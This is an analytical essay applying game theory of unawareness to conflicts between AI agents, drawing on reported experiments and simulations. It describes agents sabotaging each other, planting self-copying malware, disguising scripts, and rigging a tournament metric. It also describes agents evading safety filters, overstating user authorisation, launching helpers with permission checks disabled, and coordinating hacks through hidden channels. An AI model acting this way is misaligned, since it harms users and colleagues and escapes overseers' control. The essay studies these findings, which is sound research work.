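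If B complains, A has to revise its whole picture of the situation. The script A thought harmless has been destroying B's work, and B may have caused any faults A noticed earlier. Heifetz and colleagues stress that players who become aware of new possibilities have to reinterpret what others did before. A could not have planned for this. Halpern and Rêgo point out that a player that does not realise its view is incomplete cannot prepare for a change in it, and that its strategy after the change may have nothing in common with its old one.

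Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, distinguishes learning, in which a player discards possibilities, from discovery, in which it adds them. He calls a game "self-destroying" if rational play can destroy a player's view of it, as happens to A here. He proves that every finite game has a series of discoveries that leads to a game where rational play brings no more surprises. Even then, the players' views may differ. If B had quietly given up, for example, A could have gone on believing it was alone.

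A belief that others are unaware can also keep the peace. In an example from *Games with Unawareness*, two players face ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each knows that it could attack but thinks the other has never considered attacking. Mutual restraint earns each player 2 a round, a one-sided attack earns the attacker 3, and mutual attack earns nothing. Since an attack would reveal the option to the other player, each plans to hold back for nine rounds and attack in the last, expecting a total of 21. Both are surprised when the other attacks too. If each had known that the other was fully aware, reasoning backward from the last round would have led them to attack from the first.

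Players may also suspect that they are unaware of something. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that a country may be more willing to make peace overtures if it believes its enemy has some new technology, even one it cannot imagine.

### A suspect missing from the list

In 1972 the economist George Shackle complained that game theory had eliminated surprise from war by assuming that players know everything that can happen. Schipper quotes this complaint and argues that games with unawareness can model surprise. But the papers that developed these games mostly use contracts, deliveries and concerts as examples, and contain very little about how conflicts escalate.

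Heifetz and colleagues come closest, in another version of the expert example. The decision-maker, surprised by the expert's advice, looks for conditions that would explain it and wrongly settles on ones in which the expert's interests are opposed to hers. She then rejects good advice, although their interests are identical.

An agent can make a similar mistake just by applying Bayes's rule to an incomplete list of explanations. Suppose that something damages an agent's work on each of three occasions. Suppose also that a single explanation accounts for all three incidents and that, given this explanation, the incidents are independent of each other. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

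| Explanation | Prior | Chance of damage each time | After three incidents, full list | After three incidents, rival missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur | 5% | 0.9 | 31% | 84% |
| Another agent with an incompatible task | 10% | 0.9 | 63% | not considered |
| Accidents | 85% | 0.2 | 6% | 16% |

With the full list, the probability of a saboteur is

(0.05 × 0.9³) / (0.05 × 0.9³ + 0.10 × 0.9³ + 0.85 × 0.2³) ≈ 0.31.

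An agent that has never considered the innocent rival splits all the probability between the other two explanations, so it starts with about 5.6 percent for a saboteur and 94.4 percent for accidents. The same three incidents then raise the probability of a saboteur to 84 percent.

More evidence makes the error worse. The unaware agent puts the chance of a saboteur at 21 percent after one incident, 54 percent after two and 96 percent after four. An agent with the full list never puts it above one-third, because a rival would explain the damage equally well and was twice as likely to begin with. If a lockout is worthwhile once a saboteur is more likely than not, only the unaware agent locks everyone out, and it does so after the second incident.

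The unaware agent correctly judges that a saboteur is more than five times as likely as a run of accidents, but it mistakenly assumes that these are the only possible explanations.

Theorists disagree about whether an unaware agent's probabilities should be rescaled versions of the correct ones. Feinberg has used this rule for chance events in some of his work. Halpern and Rêgo think it makes sense only if the probabilities are objective, and Heifetz and colleagues consider it natural in only some contexts. The choice makes little difference here, since the probability of a saboteur would still have reached 83 percent if the rival's 10 percent had all been added to the probability of accidents. The accident rate matters far more. If accidents did damage half the time instead of one time in five, the unaware agent would put the chance of a saboteur at only 26 percent.

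Leaving a possibility off the list can also make an agent too trusting. If the agent had thought of the rival but not the saboteur, it would be 91 percent sure that the damage came from an innocent rival. An agent that could think only of accidents would keep looking for faults, much as Iran's engineers did while Stuxnet was wrecking their centrifuges.

An agent could guard against such errors by reserving some probability for explanations it has not thought of. Halpern and Rêgo model games in which a player can allow for moves it cannot describe, and they mention that the same approach could cover unknown players. But the agent would have to guess how likely an unknown cause is to do damage. If it reserves 10 percent for unknown causes and guesses that they do damage half the time, it still ends up 65 percent sure of a saboteur.

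### Whether the unaware agent is rational

The unaware agent updates its beliefs correctly, but its set of hypotheses is incomplete. Dekel and colleagues describe unawareness as one aspect of bounded rationality, the rationality of agents with limited ability to reason. By that standard, the agent on the server is not fully rational, however well it calculates.

Other theorists judge players by the game they believe they are in. Feinberg describes players as acting rationally given their own view of the game, even when the result is bad for all of them. *Unawareness of Theorems* likewise studies agents that are "otherwise rational" but make mistakes because they have never thought of some theorem. One argument for this view is that an agent cannot decide to consider something that hasn't occurred to it, and a search for every possible explanation would never end.

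However, some possibilities are easy to think of, and an agent on a company's server has good reason to expect other users. Three incidents in a row were also a sign that its list might be incomplete, because before the damage began it would have put the chance of that at less than 5 percent. When something so unlikely happens, it makes sense to look for other explanations before locking everyone out.

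Feinberg also counts a player as "unaware" if it leaves something out of its model because other things seemed more important. This sense probably fits a language model better than the strict one, because its training data will have included a lot about shared servers. If it overlooks other users, it has failed to use something it knows. Asking it to list everything that could have caused the damage, without giving it any new facts, might lead it to consider the rival. If that stopped the attack, the agent already had the information it needed.

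## An experiment with AI agents given incompatible tasks

Anthropic put AI agents in much this position in its turf-war experiment, published on 13 August 2026. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine ran an application's backend (its server-side code), written in Python. One agent had instructions to convert the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, observing each episode for four hours.

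Converting a backend means replacing the old version, so at most one of the three agents could finish its task as given. The agents also had enough control over the shared machine to do serious damage. One noted in its reasoning that it had root access, which lets a user change or delete almost anything on a machine, including other people's accounts.

### From strange changes to sabotage

When an agent installed its version of the backend, it interfered with the other two agents' work. They noticed the interference and soon worked out that someone else was on the server, but they still had to guess what the others were trying to do. According to Anthropic, every model it tested quickly assumed that the others were impeding it on purpose.

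The assumption of hostility was false at first. An agent that replaced a Rust program with a Go program was following its own orders, and the damage was a side effect. But the agents acted on the assumption by sabotaging each other, which made it true. After that, anyone looking at the latest attack would have seen real aggression but, like the later leaders in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of conflict cycles, could easily have missed that it was retaliation.

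The agents wrote scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' programs, disabled each other's accounts, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. Anthropic describes increasingly aggressive malware that could copy itself. The agents put much of their effort into hiding what they were doing. An agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to pass off its Rust program as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent gave a script that attacked the others' programs a harmless-looking name to make it harder to find and stop.

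Disguises like these could lead an agent to retaliate against the wrong rival, though Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened.

The Opus 4.6 agent's plan also shows that it already knew a rival wanted a TypeScript program on the server and had set up a script to guard it, yet it still chose deception. It may not have considered that the rival was also following a user's orders.

Some agents went on to consider locking the others out. One running on Mythos Preview thought about removing the other two agents' access, which it called "very aggressive" and "potentially harmful to real colleagues". In the passage that Anthropic quotes, it compared this only with an endless war that would leave the server unusable. A lockout would have looked much worse if the agent had also compared it with sending the others a short message to ask what they were trying to do.

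### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one refused to continue. It ended in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining episodes never settled.

With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or not at all, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

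In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. The results count these episodes as truces, so they understate how often the agents escalated and don't show that Mythos 5 agents were peaceful 98 percent of the time. Anthropic says that Mythos-class models often lock out their rivals before resolving the conflict productively. It concludes that a more capable model does not necessarily coordinate better, and may simply resort to force sooner.

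The three agents in each episode were also copies of one model, which probably made truces easier to reach. If each agent is willing to make peace in 80 percent of episodes, three agents deciding independently will all be willing in only 51 percent, while three that always decide alike will all be willing in 80 percent. Copies of a model tend to act alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their code the same name, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time.

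Agents from several companies might therefore reach fewer truces than Mythos 5 did with copies of itself, but they might also start fewer fights. If all three agents react to interference by defending their work, none of them asks what is going on. In a mixed group, one agent might write to the others before any of them has attacked.

### What changed before a truce

The agents that made peace had managed to tell each other what they were trying to do. They came to see the others' actions as the result of conflicting orders and not of hostility, and then they stopped escalating. Many apologised, in text files or in the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. They removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. "My peers have behaved with integrity," wrote one Opus 4.8 agent. "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." (A daemon is a program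 that runs in the background.)

This is roughly what one would expect if missing information had kept the fight going. The three tasks were as incompatible as before, yet the agents stopped fighting once they understood each other. But the understanding may not have caused the peace, because an agent already inclined to stop may be more willing to write to its rivals and believe an innocent explanation. To test this, an experimenter would have to give the explanation to some groups of agents and withhold it from others.

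Much of the information was also available before anyone sent a message. A saboteur could just delete the Rust program, so a working TypeScript program in its place suggests that somebody has a TypeScript task. Take the same priors as before, 5 percent for a saboteur and 10 percent for a rival with an incompatible task. Say that a saboteur would leave behind a working program in another language one time in twenty, and that such a rival would do so nine times in ten. The odds in favour of the rival are then

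(0.10 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.05) = 36 to 1.

These numbers are invented, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would make sabotage the more likely explanation. An agent that saw the TypeScript program and still assumed hostility had probably ignored good evidence or never thought of the innocent explanation.

Each agent knew its own orders, which the others could only infer. A separate experiment by Anthropic tested how well agents share such private facts. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for example in a hiring decision. The facts that all four had supported the wrong choice, and each fact that should have changed their minds was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups running on other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Mythos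 5, the best of these models at pooling private facts, also made truces in nearly every episode of the turf war. That could be a coincidence, since Mythos 5 differs from the other models in many ways, but a truce does seem to need the same skill.

### A tournament with a likely winner

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament. They agreed to compare the application's performance in each language and let the winner have the codebase.

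One Rust agent proposed that the agents agree on an objective criterion they could all check, expecting Rust to win. In its reasoning it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled", and it looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. It also reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", which means picking a measure for the result it will give. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

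Fearon thought that rivals could usually find a way around a prize that cannot be divided, and a tournament is one way to do it. Only one language could end up on the server, but the agents could divide the chances of winning. If a fight would give each agent a one-in-three chance of getting its way and do each of them damage worth a tenth of the prize, fighting is worth about 23 percent of the prize to each agent. The Go and TypeScript agents would both do better in a tournament that gave each of them more than a 23 percent chance, even if Rust won up to 53 percent of the time.

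If Rust was almost certain to win, the other two agents should have refused if they cared only about their own tasks. The Rust agent therefore had a reason to hide how confident it was, much as a government has a reason to misstate its resolve. The other two may not have noticed the bias, or they may have cared about more than their own tasks.

The agents kept their word afterwards, which points to the second explanation. Once the Go agent had lost, honouring the result did nothing for its own task, and it could have gone back to sabotage. Fearon considered this commitment problem a main cause of war. Anthropic calls the tournament a commitment device that the agents had negotiated, but it mentions no penalty for breaking the agreement. Perhaps the losers thought that the result was fair or that more fighting would achieve nothing.

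The users had no say in what their agents did. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a blog post about the experiment, objects that two of the three users lost what they had asked for because of a deal among the agents. A performance test also doesn't settle which language a company should use, since the company's programmers may know only one of the three languages. The agents that asked for a human to step in left the choice of language to people.

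### Why some models did better

All the models began with the same facts missing, so the missing facts cannot explain why Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce and the older models mostly did not. Anthropic suspects that successful coordination depends partly on whether a model consistently thinks about what others want and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do so, and Anthropic blames this for the worst behaviour it saw. If that is right, their trouble lay at least partly in how they used information. (Whether such behaviour amounts to misalignment is a further question.)

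The other factor it suggests is how agents handle their freedom to act without supervision. Developers want agents to get past obstacles on their own, because an agent that asks a question every few minutes saves the user little work. But a rival's program can look like another obstacle. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy new shoes and assumes it will consider size and budget. A user who asks for a backend in Rust presumably also assumes the agent won't disable a colleague's account. An agent that follows the instruction too literally misses this assumption, and a more capable one can do more damage before anybody notices.

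Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, offers a similar diagnosis in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published two weeks after the experiment. He worries about overeagerness, in which an agent pursues its task with too little regard for anything else. Developers make heavy use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. He thinks that as they push this further, ever subtler mistakes could set off conflicts, even among agents that are supposed to cooperate.

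Training agents to give way more easily would also have dangers. Anderson describes a group of OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. They coordinated through a hidden message board, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI believes that part of the cause was training agents to work under a lead agent, which made them defer to other agents. An agent that readily drops its own task for the group's would be unlikely to start a turf war, but it might readily join other agents in doing something more harmful.

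Training agents to stand up to others can also backfire. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated competition between vending-machine businesses. Anderson reports that this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training and some business-specific training out of Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 agents sabotaged each other in the turf war, so the sabotage cannot be due to that training alone.

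### What the design leaves open

Anthropic reports no episodes in which the agents learned about each other at the start. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the fighting came from ignorance. Three informed agents might have asked a human in the first minute to choose a language. They might instead have raced to lock each other out, knowing that only one of them could succeed.

The incompatible tasks make it even harder to isolate the effect of ignorance, because they gave the agents a real reason to fight. A useful comparison would give each agent a different part of the program to convert, still without telling it about the others. The agents might overwrite each other's files by accident, but all three could finish their tasks. If they fought anyway, a much better explanation than conflicting orders would be that they mistook accidental interference for deliberate interference.

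*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that agents doing this kind of work should not have administrator rights, because those rights make lockouts possible. It also suggests having a central coordinator choose one language before the work begins. The coordinator would need real authority, since just naming one agent the boss may achieve little. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game, assigning one agent the role of chief executive in a prompt made little difference to the results.

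Both measures sound sensible, but they change other things besides what the agents know. Even if they worked, that would not show that ignorance had caused the fighting.

All the models were Anthropic's own, and the experiment did not mix them. With 120 episodes, chance could have shifted the 98 percent figure by only a few points. But that figure is for copies of Mythos 5 on this server with these tasks, and changing the model, server or tasks could shift it far more.

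### Later tests and clashes in real use

Anderson found almost no tests with several agents in system cards, the reports developers publish on how they tested a new model. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has a section on multi-agent work, but the section is under capabilities, and the table of contents lists no repeat of the turf war.

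In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a much larger group of agents with almost the opposite arrangement. A thousand agents shared one goal, a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and finished it in 28.7 hours. A lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, and all of them used a common database to claim tasks and leave notes. Each agent had its own machine and code branch, and an automatic filter checked every command and file edit before it ran.

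In an earlier project on the same theorem, the agents lost track of each other's work and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this by moving them to a platform with a shared record of which parts still needed proof. Martin's account suggests that better information helps agents that already want the same thing. It is weak evidence about three agents that each want a different language, because the proof team had a common goal, a leader and separate machines.

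Even agents with a common goal can damage each other's work. When Martin and his colleagues tried to run 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. In one of Anthropic's other experiments, agents that had to share a job queue with no way to coordinate sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. An agent that knew only that its jobs kept failing might well have suspected an attack, even though such failures can happen without any agent being hostile.

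How often deployed agents end up in a turf war is unknown. Anthropic says that behaviour it saw in real deployment inspired the experiment, but it does not describe that behaviour or say how common it was. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* describes the combination of conflicting tasks and root access as rare in normal use, but gives no data. The frequency of turf wars depends on how often agents with incompatible tasks meet and on what they do next, and the experiment provides evidence only about what they do next. A company that runs 100,000 agent sessions a month would have ten such meetings a month if they happened in one session in 10,000, and a thousand if they happened in one in 100.

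The incidents Anderson reviews don't help much with this, because the agents in them cooperated instead of fighting. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, he discusses a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking parts for different Claude agents. He also describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. Copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate with other agents.

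Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in its own offices provides a little more evidence on how often a single agent oversteps its limits to finish a job. The company caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, the model also started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and in all of them the model was trying to complete the user's task. But that rate comes from everyday work, where an agent presumably seldom finds another agent undoing what it has just done.

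## Simulations that change what AI agents can see of each other

Anthropic does not report a version of its turf-war experiment in which the agents knew about each other from the start. That comparison is easy to make in a simulated game, because a researcher can tell agents a fact about their rivals or withhold it by changing a few lines of the prompt.

### A resource game with hidden or visible neighbours

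In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) simulated a planet shared by twenty agents. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, made every agent's decisions. Each agent starts with 5 blocks of polluting industry, 10 of clean industry and 5 of weapons. It can build more and can attack one neighbour per turn. The agents also share a biosphere. Every turn, it loses one block for each block of polluting industry, and one for each weapon an agent holds beyond its number of clean blocks. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. Otherwise the game ends after 40 turns, or sooner if only one agent is left.

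In half of a first batch of 96 runs, the agents could see how many blocks of each kind their neighbours had. In the other half they saw only their own. Seeing the neighbours nearly tripled the number of attacks. Yet the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 3.5 to 22.6 percent, and about twice as many runs ended in coexistence. When the neighbours' stocks were hidden, 39 of 48 runs ended in extinction. Average survival was 0.55 either way. (That figure must include agents still standing when the biosphere ran out. If extinction counted as zero survivors, the average with hidden stocks could not have been above 9 in 48, or 0.19.)

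More attacks and more coexistence can occur together because "coexistence" only means that several agents reach turn 40, however much they fought. The combat rules also make fighting good for the biosphere. An attacker wins if it has more weapons than its target. Both then lose as many weapons as the target had, and the attacker takes some of the target's industry, up to the number of weapons the attacker has left.

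Suppose A has 20 weapons, B has 15, and each has 5 polluting and 10 clean blocks. The biosphere loses 25 blocks a turn, 10 to their industry and 15 to their surplus weapons. If A attacks, the fight destroys 30 weapons and A takes B's polluting industry. A then has 5 weapons, B has none, and the biosphere loses only 10 blocks a turn.

The agents learned about their neighbours' strength but not their intentions, so this result doesn't rule out the idea that ignorance leads to aggression. An agent that can't see its target's weapons doesn't know whether an attack will succeed, while one that can see them can pick out weak targets. Abbink and colleagues found the same pattern with students, who struck far less often when they could not see each other's rockets. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear comes from not knowing what the other side wants, and the agents in this game never knew that.

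Hiding stocks may have done harm in another way. Twenty agents that never built or attacked anything would reduce the biosphere by 100 blocks a turn, or 4,000 over the whole game. Half of the runs began with at least 6,000 blocks, so the agents in those runs could have avoided extinction by doing nothing. That was true of 24 of the 48 groups with hidden stocks, but at most 9 of those 24 avoided it. The other 15 or more must have built extra polluting industry or extra weapons. If they built weapons, hiding the neighbours' stocks led to an arms race instead of attacks, as one would expect from frightened agents.

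This batch varied the information agents had, but it was exploratory, and Bhandary and colleagues ran each combination of settings only once. Runs with visible neighbours also lasted longer, so some of the extra attacks reflect extra turns. All the agents had been told, falsely, that clean industry could restore the biosphere. This can't by itself explain the difference between the two halves of the batch, but agents that knew the truth might have built less in both.

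In a second batch, all the agents could see their neighbours, and in most runs they could also announce whom they would attack next. Announcements cut the share of runs ending in extinction from 40 to 7 percent, but attacks rose from 303 to 334 a run and the share of agents that survived fell from 65 to 35 percent.

Agents did something other than what they had announced 44 percent of the time even without permission to lie, and 65 percent of the time with it. Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, although an agent may have changed its mind when it saw its target arm. In at most about 2 percent of announcements, an agent announced peace and then attacked. When agents could also see how truthful each neighbour had been, extinctions fell from 13 percent to zero, again with almost no change in the amount of fighting.

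The last test was to tell agents how much of the biosphere remained. When there was little, attacks fell from 284 to 223 a run, though every run still ended in extinction. When there was plenty, the agents used more of it and left 57 percent instead of 73. (The paper's abstract has this backwards and reports that the information reduced depletion.)

### Nuclear crises played by language models

Simulations of crises between states usually have much richer stories but do not vary what the players know. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each run began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the nations chose from 27 actions, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that all five models escalated in some form and that arms races began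 even from a neutral start.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran games between two rival nuclear powers, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each side had figures for the other's military strength and a description of the other's leader. Both remembered past moves, although older ones faded unless they had been serious betrayals. Neither side knew the other's plans. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

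Claude gained an advantage by sometimes acting differently from its signals. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, which earned it a reputation for reliability. At middle levels, its actions were more aggressive than its signals 70 percent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals at most half the time, and its rivals trusted it much less.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, occasionally replacing a model's action with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident knew that the action was accidental. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of games. The noisy repeated games posed the same problem, but these players could reason about it in words. Claude reasoned that its rival would mistake an earlier accident for strategy, which would provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

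In 95 percent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing a step below it. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear step, from a show of force upwards, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

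There were so few games that most of the more detailed results rest on a handful of cases. Payne argues, for example, that credible threats can speed up a conflict, based on one game in which two copies of Claude believed each other's threats and reached nuclear use by turn 4. The evidence that deadlines matter is slightly stronger. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in deadline games about 3 percent of the time. But as Payne points out, the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain the wins.

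Every game included hidden plans and secret accidents, so these results don't show how much either contributed to escalation. Payne could test the effect of the accidents by replaying the same crises with the accidents announced. In these games, ignorance alone was not enough to cause escalation. In a scenario about a threatened alliance, Claude and Gemini reached the threat of strategic nuclear attack, and their game ended within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear posturing, although they had no more information about each other's plans.

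Some of the aggression probably came from the prompts. In every game about a shift in power, models reasoned that they had to act before their chance was gone, which Payne takes as support for theories about rising powers. But his instructions said that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited them when it made a strategic nuclear threat. The models also discussed escalation ladders and profiting from a "madman" reputation, ideas that Cold War strategists made famous. They may have been repeating text about superpower crises in their training data as much as responding to the simulated crisis.

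### The same facts in different words

Rewording a prompt without changing its facts shows how much of a model's escalation is unrelated to information. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) does this by translating the prompt. The model advises a country with nuclear weapons on the last round of a conflict with a country that has none. The prompt makes clear that the opponent cannot retaliate.

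When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of 30 runs in English and never in Japanese. In a follow-up, Touchent kept the English prompt but told the model which language to reason in. The model launched 37 percent of the time when told to reason in Japanese and 93 percent when told to reason in English, more than double its rate with the English prompt alone.

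Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about atomic bomb survivors in the training data influenced the models. This is plausible but hard to check, and no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of the language.

Memorised history may also explain a result from Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models the same crises but varied which country the model was advising. Seven of the eight recommended nuclear threats or strikes most often when advising North Korea. The scenarios left out present-day alliances, so the models had to rely on their own assumptions about how North Korea behaves, or should behave. A model might react just as strongly to the name of its opponent.

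They also asked every question five times, with the answers in random order, and all five replies agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. If single decisions vary this much, a crisis involving dozens of them could easily turn out differently on a second run, and Payne ran most crises only once.

### Telling agents how long they will play

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a more controlled test. Two agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The payoffs rank the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. If neither agent attacks, the game ends after ten periods, but in the basic version the agents don't know this. Chupilkin ran each version 80 times, 20 with each of four models.

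| Version | Games with an attack | Attacks in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown | 52 of 80 | 51 |
| Two agents, told there are 10 periods | 80 of 80 | 60 |
| Two agents that can send messages, length unknown | 34 of 80 | 33 |
| Three agents, length unknown | 65 of 80 | 59 |

Telling the agents how long the game would last, with nothing else changed, made peace impossible to sustain. Claude Sonnet went from attacking in none of 20 games to attacking in all 20. Players who know when a prisoner's dilemma will end can reason backward from the last period to an attack in the first. Agents who didn't know when the game would end had a reason not to attack.

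The models may have recalled this argument rather than worked it out. Gemini wrote that it would use "backward induction", the textbook name for the argument, and the prisoner's dilemma is probably the most written-about game, so a model that recognises it can recall the standard answer. This is less of a concern in the shared biosphere game, which is more unusual.

Allowing messages seems to have reduced the number of attacks, and Chupilkin credits the messages with helping agents signal their intentions and build trust. But an agent could only read a message in the period after its rival sent it. Nearly all the attacks, and the entire drop from 51 to 33, came in the first period, before any agent had read a message. Each version had only one attack after that. The agents must have been responding to the knowledge that they could talk, or to a prompt that mentioned talking, and hardly at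 all to what the other agent told them.

### Telling players whom they face

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) varied what they told models about their opponent's identity. In each of the game's 20 rounds, a player gets 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 60 percent and the two players split it equally, so a player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, but both do better if both contribute. The researchers told some models only that they were playing "another AI agent" and told others, falsely, that they were playing a copy of themselves.

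The effect depended on the rest of the prompt. When the prompt told both players to maximise their own payoff, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each contributed about 3 points more per round if they thought they faced themselves. When it told both to prioritise collective welfare, they contributed less if they thought they faced themselves. After Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons and stopped repeating the rules every round, the 3-point increase shrank to about half a point or less. In a third version, four real copies of Sonnet 4 with the collective prompt contributed more when they knew they were playing copies of themselves, the opposite of the two-player result with that prompt.

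Knowing that a rival is a copy of itself can change what a model does, but nobody could have predicted the direction of the change from that information alone. Players in the game also can't attack each other and can only be more or less generous. The game is therefore weak evidence about whether the agents in the turf war would have fought less if they had known from the start that they were all the same model.

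Experiments on people handle this problem better. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people play 30 rounds of an auction much like the dollar auction, with a prize of 100 points in each round. Some faced another person and some faced one of two AI agents, one trained to imitate people and the other to play well against them. Separately, Ferraz and Houf varied what they told players about their opponent, without ever lying. For example, someone who read "a human or an AI" might face either. This let them compare people who had the same kind of opponent but had read different descriptions of it.

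The median price rose by 6.7 points when the description of the opponent mentioned a human and fell by 8.8 points when it mentioned an AI trained to play optimally. Calling the opponent simply "an AI" made no detectable difference. The descriptions mainly changed how often people raised their own bid when they were ahead. Such a raise wins nothing directly, so it may be an attempt to intimidate. People may have thought a person would scare more easily than an optimising machine.

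Whether the opponent was actually a person or an AI agent also affected the results. Prices were about 9 points lower against either AI agent, but both players ended the 30 rounds in profit in only 5.1 percent of these pairs, compared with 14.9 percent when two people played. Some pairs of people had settled into taking turns to win at low prices. The AI agents rarely did, probably because they had learned from 206 human pairs, and both players had ended in profit in only 28 of those. Describing the opponent to the agents would not have taught them to take turns. Researchers could use the same design with language models as the players to separate the effect of what a model is told about its rival from the effect of how the rival behaves.

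Accurate information about a rival helps only if the agent uses it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined the internal activity of language models as they played games of incomplete information. Simple classifiers trained on this activity could identify the opponent's strategy much better than the models could when asked. The models also struggled to retain this information over time and to act on it. Similarly, in one of Payne's games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast another empty threat. The game ended that turn in all-out nuclear war.

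## Supplying the missing information, and when that backfires

The agents in the turf-war experiment could have learned about each other in the first minute from a register listing who was working on the server and on what task. Each agent would then have had an innocent explanation for the first strange change to its files, though their tasks would still have been incompatible.

### Who is there and who did what

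If every agent also signs its actions with an identifier, a log can show which agent changed what. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for AI agents that run telephone and data networks. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. The draft has no official standing and expires on 12 December 2026.

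An earlier draft defined a channel for such agents to talk, but it barely covered what should happen when two agents' actions conflict. Janz and colleagues want agents to use the channel to exchange goals, plans and proposed actions before acting, in a form that software can check. Agents would have to prove their identity, and any decision that settles a conflict by changing the network would have to leave a record for later audit.

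Software can catch some conflicts before the agents act. For example, it can find the contradiction if one agent must keep a mobile cell's speed below 5 megabits per second and another must keep it above 8. The same kind of check could have found the contradiction among the three turf-war tasks.

Other conflicts appear only in operation. Janz and colleagues describe several programs that are expanding the same service, each working correctly. One takes radio capacity from a neighbouring service within a fraction of a second, another needs up to several minutes to reroute traffic, and a third is already letting in new users. For a while the neighbouring service runs too slowly, although no program's plan contradicts another's. For such cases, Janz and colleagues recommend trying changes on a simulated copy of the network first and undoing any that still go wrong, but they report no test of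 these proposals.

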